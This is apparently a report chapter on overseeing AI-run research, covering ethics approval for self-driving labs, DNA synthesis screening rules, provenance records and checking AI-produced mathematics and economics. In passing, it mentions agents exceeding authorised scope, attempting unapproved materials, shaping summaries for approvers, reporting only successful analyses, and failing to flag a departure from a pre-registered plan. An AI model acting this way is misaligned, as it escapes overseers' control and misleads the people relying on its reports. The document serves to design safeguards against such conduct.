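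Investigators must get the review committee's approval before they change a study's plan. Under the Common Rule, the main US regulation on human research, the only exception is a change needed to remove an immediate hazard to participants. This works because people change their plans infrequently. A committee that meets once a month can keep up with a psychologist who amends a study twice a year.

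In a self-driving laboratory, the plan changes after every result, so most of the experiments haven't been designed when the review committee meets. The committee can treat each new experiment as an amendment, which stops work after every result, or treat the whole series as one protocol, which means approving experiments that nobody has described. The responsible investigator has chosen none of the individual experiments and may not know which one is running.

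Committees already approve some experiments without seeing every detail in advance. In an adaptive clinical trial, the protocol states how early results may change the doses or the allocation of patients, and the committee approves those rules with the rest of the protocol. Biosafety committees often approve a set of procedures with a set of materials, without reviewing each run. But in these cases a person wrote the list of possible changes, and it was short enough for the committee to read.

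### A study that agents ran on people

Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, describe what they believe is the first experiment with human participants that AI agents conducted from start to finish. The system belongs to Explore Science, an Australian company that funded the work and employs four of the seven authors. More than 50 agents, running on publicly available language models from several developers, worked under one coordinating agent. They produced three psychology papers about visual working memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. Each paper took about 17 hours, not counting data collection, and cost about $114 in model usage. Participant payments came to about $4,500.

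The agents formed hypotheses and searched the literature to check that these were new. They then designed the study, calculated how many participants it needed and wrote a pre-registration, a statement of the hypotheses and planned analyses that researchers file before they see any data. Another agent set the recruitment criteria and wrote the code that created a draft study on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. After 288 people had taken part, agents cleaned the data, wrote thousands of lines of analysis code and drafted the papers.

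Bellberry, an Australian ethics committee, approved the studies, and people controlled everything the participants would experience. The agents could use only two established tasks and one questionnaire, which they received as a finished online experiment with a consent form. The software could have launched the study with a single command, but a person checked the settings and launched it by hand. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants throughout data collection. The online platforms removed identifying information before the agents saw any data.

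Bellberry therefore approved something close to an ordinary online psychology study, in which the agents chose the questions and the analyses. One of the system's agents reviews the results and can send the project back for another experiment, the feature that fits worst with a fixed protocol. But all three papers used data from the single launch, so the system never went back to participants for another experiment.

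The faults that Wehr and colleagues report are mostly scientific. Expert reviewers found misrepresented theories, claims that the data did not support and, in one paper, different participant numbers in different sections. Another paper was confused about a threshold that was 70% in the pre-registration and 65% in the analysis. This change harmed no one, but ethics committees depend on investigators to notice and report departures from the plan, and the agents did not clearly flag this one. By its own calculation, the third study needed 566 participants, but it used the 277 usable records from the first study, which weakens its finding of negligible relationships.

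Wehr and colleagues also found that mistakes made early in a project tended to persist. Later checks seldom removed a false premise once the agents had begun reasoning from it. This suggests that reviewers should spend most of their time on the research question and the design, which are also what an ethics committee reviews.

The system's built-in safety measures, such as time limits on code and checks on downloaded software, mainly protect computers. The fixed tasks, the manual launch and the two experimenters protected the participants. A system that designed its own tasks would need another safeguard to replace the fixed tasks, and one that launched a study every day would make it harder to rely on manual launches and two experimenters. Agents can also use old data to study new questions with very little extra work, as in the second and third studies, so consent forms should tell participants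 whether that will happen. King raises the harder question of whether consent to one project lets researchers feed the data into a general scientific model whose later uses nobody can foresee.

### Why committees have to approve a range

Suppose a self-driving laboratory runs 200 experiments a day and a person spends five minutes approving each one. The approvals would take 16.7 hours a day, more than two people can do in an eight-hour day. One person working eight hours without a break would have 2.4 minutes per experiment. At 1,000 experiments a day, the approvals would take 83 hours.

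People can still approve experiments individually where experiments are slow. Zitnik envisions biomedical research in which scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. A laboratory whose experiments take a week each could work this way indefinitely. King opposes a general rule requiring human approval of every machine action, because it may slow research without making it more reliable. He would base the amount of oversight on how well the system has performed, how uncertain its behaviour is, how serious an error would be and whether anyone could undo it.

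For a fast laboratory, then, the committee has to approve a permitted range, meaning written limits within which the agent may choose its own experiments. Software checks every proposed experiment against these limits before the equipment receives any instructions, and sends any that fall outside to a person. If 2% of the 200 experiments fall outside, a reviewer can spend half an hour on each of those four. If the reviewer also spends five minutes on each of ten permitted runs chosen at random, review takes 170 minutes a day instead of 1,000, and each unusual experiment gets six times as much of the reviewer's time as before.

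Random checks find recurring faults, but slowly. Suppose two of the 200 daily runs are unsafe in a way the limits fail to catch. A reviewer who samples ten runs a day has about a 10% chance each day of seeing at least one of them, and would take about ten working days on average to find the problem. By then the laboratory would have carried out about 20 unsafe runs. That delay is acceptable if the fault wastes reagents, but not if it could injure someone. Experiments that might do irreversible harm should therefore always need individual approval, however reliable the agent has been.

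A permitted range might contain the following:

| | Online study of people | Automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions** | Tasks and questionnaires that the committee has read | Named procedures and instruments, with highest and lowest settings |
| **People or materials** | Who may take part and who may not | An inventory of approved materials |
| **Combinations** | Which tasks may occur in one session | Which steps and materials the agent must keep apart |
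| **Running totals** | Participants recruited, minutes per person, repeat invitations | Quantities used and stored, money spent, runs per day |
| **Purpose** | Questions that the consent form covers | Research aims that people have set |
| **Reasons to stop** | A complaint, signs of distress, many people dropping out | A failed instrument, a missing sample, a reading outside the expected band |
| **Exceptions** | Who may approve a new task | Who may approve a new material or procedure |
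| **Expiry** | A date, or any change of model | A date, or any change of model or equipment |

Limits on single experiments are not enough because, as King points out, an agent may combine individually permitted operations into an unsafe sequence. Running totals deal with a similar problem, where hundreds of harmless experiments become harmful together. The approved range should also list what the agent may do, not just what it may not, since nobody can foresee every harmful action.

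Such a list rules out some of the most original work. For now this matters little because, according to King, all existing systems choose from a small, stereotyped set of actions that people have defined. Adam, for example, could choose only among growth experiments on yeast. A system that invented new kinds of measurement would repeatedly propose experiments outside the list, and human reviewers would again have to read a large share of its proposals.

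### The procedure step by step

King proposes requirements that an institution should set before it deploys an advanced AI Scientist, in proportion to the system's risk. A system that only summarises papers would face very few. The procedure is based on reasoning and ordinary safety engineering, and no one has yet shown that it works in laboratories run by agents.

The institution starts with a scientific and safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case should cover the whole laboratory, because a model that seems safe by itself can become dangerous once someone connects it to purchasing systems or equipment. The institution should revisit the case if the developer replaces the underlying model, because much of the evidence will no longer apply.

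King then wants people who did not build the system to test whether it stays within its constraints even when someone tries to make it fail. He considers a system that breaks safety constraints a scientific failure as well as a safety failure. The evaluators have to test it on the work it will do, since skill at analysing papers is weak evidence of competence in a chemistry laboratory. Before any physical run, software can check a new protocol for impossible schedules and unsafe actions, and a simulation can show whether the robots' movements are feasible. These checks remove many bad protocols but do not show that the remaining ones will work.

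Next, the institution sets permissions that keep the agent within the permitted range, and the equipment and software enforce them. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) call for explicit boundaries on any agent that can trigger physical experiments or use a cloud laboratory. They consider loosely worded instructions inadequate because agents have recently acted outside the limits people intended. King goes further and wants the emergency stop and the interlocks, which physically prevent dangerous actions, to work independently of the AI. By that standard, a safety agent like the one in the quantum-spin laboratory adds useful protection but still needs a conventional interlock as a backup. The agent running the experiments should start with narrow permissions and gain wider ones only after it has proved reliable.

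Hazardous or irreversible actions still need a person's authorisation, and the log should record who gave it, when, and what information they had. King proposes that the institution draw up a "responsibility map" beforehand, naming who may authorise each class of experiment, monitor the work, suspend the system, verify its conclusions, investigate failures and report incidents, and who is legally and ethically accountable. Dividing the work this way is more realistic than expecting one investigator to know everything. It could also lead everyone to assume that someone else was watching, so committees would do well to keep one investigator answerable for the whole arrangement.

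The laboratory also keeps an audit trail that nobody can alter unnoticed, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. King wants each entry to include evidence that the action took place, such as a balance reading or a camera image, because a log of commands only shows what the software sent. The same material can go into the provenance record that other scientists use to check the results.

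Incident reports should go to the committee, as they do now, and a laboratory run by agents should also report attempts that the limits blocked. If an agent tries 30 times in a week to use an unapproved material, the blocked attempts hurt nobody, but either the approved range is badly drawn or the agent is pursuing something that people did not intend. The committee has good reason to find out which, given the 2026 incidents in which AI companies' agents exceeded their authorised scope.

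Finally, someone must be able to suspend the system immediately. Robots work through the night, so a person with that authority must be on call then too. The institution also needs to plan how to stop experiments, because halting a robot partway through a procedure can leave a hazard on the bench, and researchers who halt a study of people still owe the participants an explanation and their payment. King adds periodic reassessment, which lets the committee narrow the permitted range as well as widen it.

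### How approval becomes a formality

King warns that putting a nominal approver at the end of an automated process can create an illusion of accountability. Approvers need enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene.

An approver in the 200-experiment laboratory could easily come to lack the time to review each proposal properly. Nearly every proposal is fine, so after a few weeks the approver stops reading closely. At 20 seconds each, the day's approvals take 67 minutes. The log still shows that a qualified person authorised all 200, and nobody has lied or broken a rule.

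Adding a person to a process doesn't automatically improve its decisions. King cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were greatest in decision-making tasks, and human involvement often made results worse when the AI was already the stronger of the two. These results are not an argument for removing approvers, because the experiments measured performance, and approvers are also there to take responsibility and to stop the rare experiment that should not happen.

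A committee can detect the problem fairly easily from the log, by checking how long approvals take, how many come in batches and how often the approver refuses or changes a proposal. It can also slip in a few proposals that ought to fail and see whether the approver rejects them. An approver who passes them needs fewer cases or more training.

Approval can become a formality in less obvious ways. If the agent writes the summary for the approver, it chooses what the approver sees, so the summary should come with the exact instructions and a separate hazard check. An approver whose own papers depend on the experiments has a reason to approve them. A committee tired of handling exceptions may also widen the permitted range until it excludes almost nothing, and the software will then report full compliance.

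### Dual-use review and orders for synthetic DNA

All of these controls are internal to the institution. King recommends overlapping safeguards, so that if one fails, others still limit what the system can do. Outsiders are responsible for some of these safeguards, and the most developed ones concern dual-use biology.

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research that called for an end to "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes biological agents more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the policy that followed in July 2026. It stops federal funding for such research in the United States and for certain research abroad, and extends independent review of other risky studies. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, is still allowed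 unless it involves an "entity of concern", but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent it designs. The White House science office will also convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

Distinguishing between designing and making was sensible when different people did them months apart. An agent connected to a laboratory can go from one to the other in minutes, without anyone writing the new proposal that would prompt a review. Until the policy changes, the institution has to require a person's authorisation whenever an agent moves from a computed design to physical work. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey have proposed in *Nature* that dual-use policies should reflect the risks of AI, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

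Experts disagree about how much AI adds to the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited by King, found that general-purpose models can give detailed help relevant to biological and chemical weapons, but that practical barriers make the real increase in risk very uncertain. In a 2025 trial, novices did laboratory work with help from language models, which often gave them wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of an analysis by SecureBio and RAND. This is mildly reassuring about the models of 2025, but the trial tested inexperienced people, and an automated laboratory does not require its user to have manual skill.

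Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, so these suppliers have a chance to stop a dangerous project. Gammack describes the check from a supplier's point of view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company compares each order with known hazards. If something matches, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack calls the arrangement largely an honour system and wants binding rules. Companies that screen would benefit from such rules because they can lose orders to competitors that skip the checks, but the complaint still seems fair.

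American policy on nucleic acid screening has tightened in stages, which *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes as a series of reactive steps by government and industry. In April 2024, a federal framework made careful purchasing a condition of government funding for the life sciences (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The May 2025 order told the White House science office to update that framework (EBRC, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, 2025). *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that a broader standard, covering what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, would apply from 13 October, but that suppliers still lacked the promised guidance.

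The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms:

- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
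- Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports reactions gathered by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, though he found some key terms vague and expected it to give institutions' biosafety officers a lot of extra work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new machines, so those already in laboratories remain open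 to misuse.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for a law that would cover everyone, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills are before both chambers of Congress, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them and require a review of the screening rules every two years. The November policy requires a review only every four years, which is a long time when AI can help people design sequences unlike any in existing databases.

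Rules outside the United States are less strict or less advanced. The British government issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 in its draft Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must still approve. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American requirements may spread screening abroad, since foreign suppliers will want access to the American market. Even optimists don't expect full coverage soon. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

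### Cloud laboratories and orders placed by agents

The American DNA policy requires a cloud laboratory to buy from certified suppliers only if it spends federal life-science funding. A laboratory that works only for private clients doesn't have to, though its supplier may screen the order anyway. Britain and the EU have an advantage here because their laws on contained work with genetically modified micro-organisms apply regardless of who pays. The operator of a cloud laboratory there has to assess the risks and notify a regulator, even if a customer's agent designed the experiment on another continent.

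One American proposal does name cloud laboratories, but its purpose is to restrict investment. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* describes a draft Treasury rule that would bar US persons from making certain investments in foreign businesses that develop these laboratories. The rule would not affect the work done inside them.

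The purchasing rule applies to a funded university whether a person or an agent places the order. If an agent buys from a cheaper, uncertified supplier, the university is in breach, and the penalty could affect all of its laboratories. The simplest precaution is to give the agent a purchasing account that works only with certified suppliers and has a spending limit.

DNA suppliers can verify that a customer is a real university without learning whether anyone there has read the order. If they ask about the intended use, an agent can write a convincing answer. Suppliers could ask each institution to name a person who will answer questions about flagged orders by telephone. Cloud laboratories could do the same for unusual experiments, which they are well placed to notice because they see the full instructions and materials as well as the DNA order.

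The rule for benchtop machines may suit agents best. Under it, a machine will not run until a separate, verified screener has approved the job, so the safeguard works even if the agent has misunderstood its instructions and nobody is in the room. King wants a broader version of this safeguard, with an independent interlock on all laboratory equipment.

### What public funders can require

Governments are starting to fund autonomous laboratories directly, which lets them set conditions beyond the legal minimum. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, chose twelve AI-scientist projects in early 2026 and gave them about nine months to show that their systems could produce new findings. The Genesis Mission, a US federal programme to speed up research with AI, has biotechnology among its priorities.

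When a funder sets a deadline for new findings, it tests what a system can do but also rewards teams for giving their agents more freedom sooner. The funder can offset this by asking for evidence of supervision at the same milestones: the range within which the agent may operate, the number of exceptions and refusals, the attempts that the limits blocked, and a demonstration that someone can stop the system out of hours. None of this requires new legislation, and most of it can be drawn from logs that a well-run laboratory already keeps.

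King wants funders to treat automated laboratories like telescopes, as facilities shared by many research groups. This would also help with supervision. A shared laboratory can afford proper interlocks and staff on call at night, which a small group often can't, and its safety team would observe many different agents on the same equipment. Funders could require it to share incident reports with other laboratories, since a fault in a widely used model is likely to affect them all.

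## Checking whether machine-produced results are true

Other people need to know whether they can rely on a project's results. Scientists have never checked most results thoroughly, and have usually repeated work only if they wanted to build on it. This becomes a much bigger problem when agents produce results faster than anyone can examine them.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes a validation bottleneck in which agents easily produce many hypotheses but testing them remains slow and expensive. One of its examples is José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's hypothesis-generating agent. Within two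 days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first matched his team's unpublished conclusion.

The essay says this insight would have saved the team years. But Penadés could recognise the right answer immediately only because his laboratory had already done the experiments. A team starting from the agent's list would have had five explanations to test. Google DeepMind's diagnosis seems right, although the company sells AI and would benefit if governments paid for more testing.

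### How many positive findings are true

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true. Each test has 80% power, meaning that it detects a real effect 80% of the time, and a 5% false-positive rate, meaning that it reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. The agent will find 40 of the 50 real effects and report about 48 effects that don't exist, so only 46% of its positive findings are true. In general, if π is the share of hypotheses that are true and α is the false-positive rate, the share of positive findings that are true is:

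(π × power) ÷ (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

If the agent instead runs 20 independent analyses of each hypothesis and reports a finding when any of them succeeds, it will find practically all 50 real effects. But each hypothesis with no real effect now has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of producing at least one false positive. The agent will therefore also report about 609 effects that don't exist, and only 8% of its findings will be true. This can happen without dishonesty, because the agent may just keep trying until something works, as people usually want software to do.

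| Procedure | Real effects found (of 50) | False positives (of 950) | Share of findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned analysis | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 20 analyses, reporting any success | 50 | 609 | 8% |
| 20 analyses, requiring at least five successes | 50 | 2 | 95% |
| One planned analysis, then one independent replication | 32 | 2 | 93% |

Preregistration brings the share back to 46% if the agent follows the plan. It works less well for existing data, because an agent can try 20 analyses in a few minutes and then preregister the one that worked. When the data already exist, someone else should hold back part of them until the agent has filed its plan.

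A complete log of attempts lets readers see how many analyses failed. A false hypothesis will succeed in about 1 of 20 analyses and a true one in about 16 of 20, so a reader with the log can easily tell them apart. The third row of the table shows the effect of using the log.

These figures assume that the analyses are independent, as if each used fresh data. An agent that analyses one dataset in 20 ways will get overlapping results, which makes the fall to 8% less severe but five successes less convincing. The calculation also leaves out faulty code and bad data, which would produce more false findings. The 5% starting figure is an illustration, and the share of true ideas could be lower if ideas become easy to generate. If agents tested so many unlikely ideas that only 1% were true, only 14% of the findings from a single planned analysis would be true.

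### Mathematics

Mathematical results take the least effort to check reliably, because a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains the limits of this check. A proof can contain a placeholder, written "sorry", which lets through everything that depends on the missing step, but it is easy to search for. It is harder to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the paper's claim. If the translation is wrong, Lean will verify a true theorem about something else, so a person has to compare the statement with the claim.

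OpenAI formalised its results in Lean for a small release in August 2026. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. But Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, a problem Lean cannot detect.

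OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger, with 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI produced them by giving an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they included a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

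If the same percentage applies to the 372 families, about 216 still need experts to check the proofs. If two referees spent 40 hours each on each of those families, the checking would take about 17,000 hours. The model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time for an average result.

OpenAI could perhaps have formalised more before publishing. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI as saying that its model took 88 hours to develop its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. The remaining results may be harder to formalise, since Lean cannot yet express some areas of mathematics. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia uses a second model to criticise proofs written in ordinary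 language. This probably catches many errors, but it doesn't give the certainty of a formal check. Google DeepMind says Aletheia solved six of the ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs was hard to establish without experts.

A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 more. OpenAI says its own audit found the problem, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts. Because later manuscripts can depend on earlier ones, checkers should start with the results that the largest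 number of others depend on.

By late November, mathematicians had not reached an overall verdict. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other authors better. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant. He said only one had a Lean proof, so the 42% may hide large differences between fields.

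A correct proof may also be of little use if nobody can follow it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. After the August release, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many attempts failed. That number matters more for arguments that Lean has not verified, because a verified proof is valid however many attempts came before it. If a model writes thousands of plausible arguments and a company publishes the most promising, some of the published ones will be wrong, for the same reason that some of the 20 analyses succeed by chance. In October OpenAI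 disclosed how many problems the model had attempted, but not the prompts.

Alex Townsend of Cornell University says OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This would have been an easy improvement and would have let experts start with results whose logic Lean had already checked. OpenAI could then have released the others in batches small enough for people to read.

### The audit of Saez and Zucman

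In economics, a computer can easily rerun an analysis but cannot determine whether it was the right analysis. An anonymous website called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* illustrates the difference. Saez and Zucman are Berkeley economists whose estimates of inequality have influenced the debate over taxing the rich. Cowen (2026) publicised the site in a blog post of the same title on 28 October, six days before Californians voted on a billionaire tax.

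The auditors gave 138 papers to two agents, one running on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on GPT-6 Astra. The agents separately recomputed the main numbers, checked whether cited sources supported the claims and looked for weak assumptions. A third agent tried to refute each criticism and graded the ones it couldn't refute. The site lists 2,035 problems, including 147 serious enough to change a headline number.

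But the audit classed only 53 of the 147 as defects and the other 94 as contested choices, according to Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution*. The audit also concluded that no problem was severe enough to overturn a paper's core result. One paper on a British wealth tax assumed that everyone worth more than £100 million pays 0.2% of their wealth in income tax. According to the audit, the study that the paper cites gives 1.2% for people worth up to £1 billion, and using that rate would cut the estimated revenue from £10 billion to £8 billion. Anyone can check this defect against the cited study. Another paper treated shareholders as paying all corporate tax, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors pay some of it. That is a choice between methods, so the audit could reasonably report how much it affects the answer but not class it as an error.

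Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job". He said his and Saez's code and data were public and other researchers had scrutinised their work for years. The auditors released neither code nor data, so nobody could examine their work in the same way. Pielke supports AI-assisted replication, but he considered the lack of code and data reason enough to ignore the audit.

The missing code matters most for the audit's claim that 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction made the paper's claim look stronger. Saez and Zucman may have resolved doubts in favour of their own conclusions, or the auditors may have told the agents to look for exaggeration. An audit of economists with opposite views, using the same instructions, would help to show which. El Espectador's opinion column *Proposición 40* says that Jason Furman of Harvard used AI to show that the audit was itself biased.

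The number of problems also means little without a comparison. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI workflow on the data and code behind 4,452 articles from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%). These may be trivial, so the figure can't be compared with the audit's 147 serious problems, but it shows that an AI will find something wrong with most economics papers. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, but the workflow is openly available, so other researchers can run it themselves.

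AI audits also create more work for people. If judging each of the 2,035 alleged problems took two hours, one expert would need more than two years to finish. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, fears an endless exchange of papers and hostile replications, and thinks nothing was gained from this one. Kelkar is a colleague of Saez and Zucman at Berkeley, but the worry is reasonable. Auditors should have to publish their code and instructions, give the authors time to reply, and separate mistakes from disputed methods. Universities and journals could refuse to act on audits that don't meet these conditions.

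### Laboratory experiments

To replicate a physical experiment, a team has to buy materials, prepare samples, learn the technique and wait for the result. For the three psychology papers that the Australian company's agents produced, paying participants cost about 13 times as much as model usage. Another team could therefore rerun the analysis for a small fraction of the cost of collecting new data. Online psychology experiments are also among the cheapest to run, since they don't involve growing cells or calibrating instruments.

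In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, a laboratory that could replicate one finding a week would need less than two years to check the 88 findings from single planned analyses, but almost 13 years to check the 659 findings from the agent that tested each hypothesis 20 times. At an assumed $20,000 per replication, the cost would rise from about $1.8 million to $13 million, which is much more than the cost of keeping a log of attempts.

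A replication may not settle whether a finding is true either. If a finding has a 46% chance of being true and a replication with 80% power fails, the chance is still 15%. With 50% power, which could easily happen if the replicators used too few samples, it would be 31%. A successful experiment can also leave the most important question open. Google DeepMind reports that Gary Peltz of Stanford tested five existing drugs against liver fibrosis in human liver cells. The two he chose did nothing, while two of the three that Co-Scientist chose blocked the scarring. This is encouraging, but someone still has to find out whether the drugs help patients.

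Automated laboratories could help check results, and governments are paying for some of them. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network, and Britain already has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. But such laboratories suit only some fields, and robots can't make cells grow faster. Google DeepMind also suggests that public research bodies rent out bench space and experimental time for testing computational predictions. That could start sooner, though the bodies would have to choose which predictions to test. They could reasonably give priority to findings that other people are about to rely on and that come with a full log of attempts.

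### What a provenance record would contain

Jimenez and colleagues propose several ways to make checking easier. Researchers who use agents to form hypotheses, write code, analyse data or draft text could publish their papers with a machine-readable provenance record and an executable pipeline (code and data that other people can run). Journals could use AI to check the code, data, statistics and citations, leaving human reviewers to judge the ideas. Funders could pay for independent reimplementations and for adversarial replications, in which researchers try to show that a result is wrong.

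They present these as open challenges and leave the details of the record to others. A useful one might contain the following:

| Part | Contents | What a checker could find |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | The hypothesis and chosen analysis, with the time of filing | Changes made after the agent saw the data |
| **Data** | Sources, versions, exclusions and a digital fingerprint of each file | Altered files, or test data that also appear in the training data |
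| **Code** | Scripts, software versions and settings | Bugs, or code that does not run |
| **Models** | Names, versions, instructions and saved outputs | Steps that depend on a model that has since changed |
| **Attempts** | Every run, including failed and discarded ones | How many analyses lie behind one success |
| **People** | Who chose, edited or stopped something, and when | How much of the work was autonomous |
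| **Physical evidence** | Sample numbers, instrument readings and images | Whether an experiment took place |
| **Claims** | A link from each number in the paper to the run that produced it | Numbers without support |

Researchers are most likely to leave out the list of attempts. Google DeepMind mentions "Human-AI Interaction Cards", short records of the prompts and outputs behind a paper's main insights. These would show where an idea came from, but readers can't tell from a record of only the successful steps whether there were also 19 failures.

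Rerunning an executable pipeline shows whether the code produces the published numbers, but it won't expose a flawed analysis, which will give the same wrong answer every time. Rerunning the code behind The AI Scientist's accepted workshop paper would not have revealed that its test and training data overlapped, but separately comparing the two datasets would have. The pipeline should include saved model outputs, because a company may withdraw the model that produced them.

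Automated checks on code are already practical, as Schwartz and colleagues have shown for economics, although people still have to decide which of the flagged discrepancies matter. Jimenez and colleagues think it is still unclear whether such tools can be trusted, and suggest openly testing reviews that people and machines do together.

### Who would keep the record and who would pay

The agent's software should write the record automatically as it works, because a person who reconstructs it afterwards will forget some things and may deliberately leave out others. The researcher's university could store it, since it already has to investigate misconduct and will usually still exist after the researcher has moved on. But universities also benefit from impressive results, so the software should send a digital fingerprint of the record to an outside registry every day. The registry would not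 see the contents, but anyone could later use the fingerprint to check whether someone had changed them. Journals and funders would get access when they needed to check a claim, and the public would get everything except personal data, dangerous methods and legitimate trade secrets.

Funders are the obvious source of money for this work. They could treat record-keeping as a normal research cost and pay the registry directly, so that small laboratories aren't at a disadvantage. Journals could pay for automated checks, though they would probably pass the expense on to authors. Replication needs its own budget, because applicants who had to fund replications from their own grants would have a reason to choose friendly replicators or cheap tests. A funder could set aside, say, 3% of a programme's budget and choose the findings and the replicators itself. For a $100 million programme, that would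 pay for 150 replications at the assumed price of $20,000 each.

### Why voluntary disclosure may fail

Many journals now ask authors to declare how they used AI. Jimenez and colleagues say that the effect on researchers is still unknown and that journals can't enforce disclosure. Disclosure also puts honest authors at a disadvantage, because an author who reports running 20 analyses looks less convincing than one who ran 20 and reports only one. Readers can't detect the omission without the log of analyses.

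Making the record compulsory would not entirely solve this, because a researcher could run attempts on another account and leave out the failures. Funders could make that riskier by inspecting a random sample of projects and comparing the record with the bills for computing and model usage. If a team paid for 20 runs and recorded one, the inspector should ask about the other 19. An inspector might miss a team that used its own computers or a free model, but the check would at least catch careless teams and make hiding failures more trouble than reporting them.

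## Screening manuscripts at journals and preprint servers

The people who first screen a manuscript rarely have a log of how the work was done, and they have little time for each paper. At arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, software and volunteer moderators check that a submission is a scholarly paper, belongs in the chosen field and doesn't copy other people's text, but not that its results are correct. If these checks raise a concern, arXiv holds the paper until a moderator decides what to do with it.

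A journal's staff check that a paper is complete and includes any ethics approval it needs, and they usually run software that looks for copied text. An editor then reads enough to judge whether the paper suits the journal and could pass peer review. Editors reject many papers at this stage, which is called desk rejection.

Screening this quickly relies on shortcuts. An editor who sees precise writing and accurate references can reasonably guess that the authors took similar care over the experiment. Moderators could also count on a limited number of papers, because each took weeks or months to produce.

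### How many more papers researchers are submitting

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. They generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

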